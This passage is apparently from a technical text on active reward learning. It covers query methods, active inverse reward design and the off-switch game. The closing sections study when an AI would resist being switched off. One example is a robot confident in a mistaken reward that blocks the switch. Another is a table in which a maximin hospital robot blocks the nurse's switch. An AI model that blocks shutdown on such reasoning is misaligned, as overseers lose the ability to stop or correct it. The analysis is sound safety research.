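The first term is large when the agent can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the part that would stay unpredictable even if the agent knew the reward function. A method by Kweon and colleagues leaves out the second term, and in one test it never stopped asking about the same cell, a jail with no exit where all actions were equally good and the demonstrator chose among them at random.

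An agent that only needs a good policy can ask for less information, because once it knows that an action is wrong, it doesn't need to know how wrong. Bajgar and colleagues therefore also measure information about whether the policy's choice in each state is correct, nearly correct or wrong. A choice is nearly correct if it loses less than ε(1 − γ), a threshold chosen because such losses at every step add up to at most ε. They prove that using this measure to decide what to ask eventually yields a policy whose shortfall is below ε with probability 1 − δ, even if the demonstrator makes mistakes.

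The proven limit on the expected number of questions is too large to be practical, at about 1.5 trillion for 100 states, 4 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1. In tests on 10 by 10 grids with two possible starting states, a variant that also weighted each state by its occupancy met the same ε and δ standard within 50 questions and had no true regret left. The unweighted version did about as well as ActiveVaR. On 8 by 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the information-based methods. Accounting for which states matter seems to have helped more than the choice between risk-based and information-based questions.

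Most of these methods need a posterior over Q-values or policies, and the samplers that provide one scale poorly. Bajgar and colleagues used QVIRL to provide it instead, and found that both ActiveVaR and questions about the reward clearly beat random questions in the lunar landing simulator. In gridworlds, questions based on QVIRL's posterior were nearly as useful as those based on ValueWalk's. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten questions, which suggests that an overconfident posterior like its own leads to worse questions as well as a worse policy.

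### Asking people to compare rewards

The agent cannot learn everything about the reward just by choosing which state to ask about. At the fork with the red tile, a competent demonstrator takes the white branch whether red is worse by 10 or by 100, so asking again hardly helps. The agent would learn more by changing the options. If the alternative to the red tile is a detour with a penalty of 50, the demonstrator crosses red when it is worse by 10 and takes the detour when it is worse by 100, so one answer is nearly enough to tell the two cases apart.

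Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to people who write reward functions. In ordinary inverse reward design, the designer writes a reward function that works in the training environment, which reveals only the best behaviour in that environment. Mindermann and colleagues instead ask the designer which of a few reward functions works best, even if none works well. In their example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking agent until it picks the right flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise night flights. Asking her to compare two reward functions, one that leads to a cheap night flight and one that leads to a more expensive daytime flight, reveals that she dislikes night flights, even though she would choose neither flight herself.

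The tests used a simulated designer, 20 questions and usually a million candidate reward functions. In a smaller test with 10,000 candidates, after as few as five questions, having the designer choose from even random short lists led to better behaviour in new environments than having the designer choose from the full list. Selecting lists that were expected to provide more information helped further. In another version, the designer sets the weight of one feature while the agent holds the others fixed.

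Mindermann and colleagues' method has two limits for cautious agents. It plans with the posterior mean, so the agent takes no special care while it is still learning. It also asks about only one training environment, so if that environment contains no lava, the agent cannot learn the weight on lava from any answer.

The agent in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) collects environments that it meets in use, asks a person the same question about each one in the batch, and plans cautiously in the meantime. The original non-batch method came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. The batch version identified it after six, three or one, depending on the size and number of batches. These counts overstate the reduction in the person's work, because the person answers each question once for every environment, which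 took 30, 15 and 10 answers respectively. Liampas also tried having the person give one answer for a whole batch, but the posterior then did not converge on a reward function.

When Liampas introduced new features gradually, the agent needed about 40 answers. Early on, caution nearly halved the variance of the policy's reward across the posterior. But it also lowered the true reward considerably, and the cautious agent caught up only when the risk-neutral agent had become optimal too. Liampas calls this "blindness to success", where the agent stays where its rewards are certain and ignores its goal. In his tests, answers improved the average result, but caution did not. He reports average losses and variances rather than the worst outcomes, so we can't tell whether caution prevented any disasters.

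### Letting a person switch the agent off

A person can also correct an agent by stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would allow this. The robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U and the robot has only a belief about it, which makes this what *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls a game of incomplete information. The robot can act at once and block the switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. A rational person lets it go ahead only if U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never below U or below 0,

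E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 ).

A risk-neutral robot therefore never loses by waiting, and it gains if U could be either positive or negative. For the tile worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −8 otherwise, the expected value is 0.1 if the robot acts at once and 0.9 if it waits. The difference of 0.8 is again the value of information, which here comes from whether the human switches the robot off.

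The incentive to wait fades as the robot becomes more confident. If its belief about U is normal with mean 1, waiting gains 0.083 over acting when the standard deviation is 1, 0.004 when it is 0.5, and about two millionths when it is 0.25. A gain this small disappears if the person sometimes makes mistakes. With the tile, the robot should wait as long as the person decides wrongly less than 47% of the time. If the probability of −8 is only 0.001, that limit drops to 0.8%. Acting without waiting can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

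Confidence in its reward estimate weakens a robot's incentive to let a person switch it off, which is a problem when that confidence is misplaced. The robot that saw terrain only as colours was certain that lava was better than the target. It would calculate that a rational person would never stop it from driving into lava, and that anyone who did must be making a mistake. It would then have a reason to block the switch just when the person most needed to use it. Good questions narrow the posterior and so weaken the incentive to wait, which is harmless only if the model behind the posterior is right.

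Risk aversion makes waiting more attractive relative to acting, but less attractive relative to switching off. For the tile, CVaR at α = 0.9 is −8 for acting and 0 for both waiting and switching off. Waiting therefore has an advantage of 8 over acting, up from 0.8 for the risk-neutral robot, and no advantage over switching off, down from 0.9. If the person ever errs, the risk-averse robot prefers to switch itself off, which is safe but accomplishes nothing.

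These results depend on switching off being worth 0 under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume this without loss of generality, which is correct for a risk-neutral robot, but a risk-averse robot's choice can depend on where the zero is set. The hospital robot, for example, might be halfway through lifting a patient. With probability 0.9, the patient finds the lift painful and wouldn't mind being left in the sling. Otherwise, the lift is fine, but being left in the sling would be terrible. A nurse holds the switch and misjudges the patient one time in five.

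| | Lift is painful | Stopping is terrible | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and block the switch | −10 | 0 | −9 | −10 |
| Let the nurse decide | −2 | −20 | −3.8 | −20 |
| Switch off | 0 | −100 | −10 | −100 |

The risk-neutral robot lets the nurse decide, but the maximin robot blocks the switch because it rates her possible mistake as worse than the pain. If the designer instead measures every option against switching off, the worst cases become −10 for continuing, −2 for letting the nurse decide and 0 for switching off. The maximin robot then switches itself off and leaves the patient in the sling.

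A designer can make a risk-averse robot accept being switched off by using switching off as the reference, but this also makes the robot ignore any harm that stopping does. It would be better to make stopping harmless first, for instance by building the robot to lower the patient before it powers down. Switching off would then be worth about the same under every hypothesis, and whether the robot lets the nurse stop it would no longer depend on the choice of reference.
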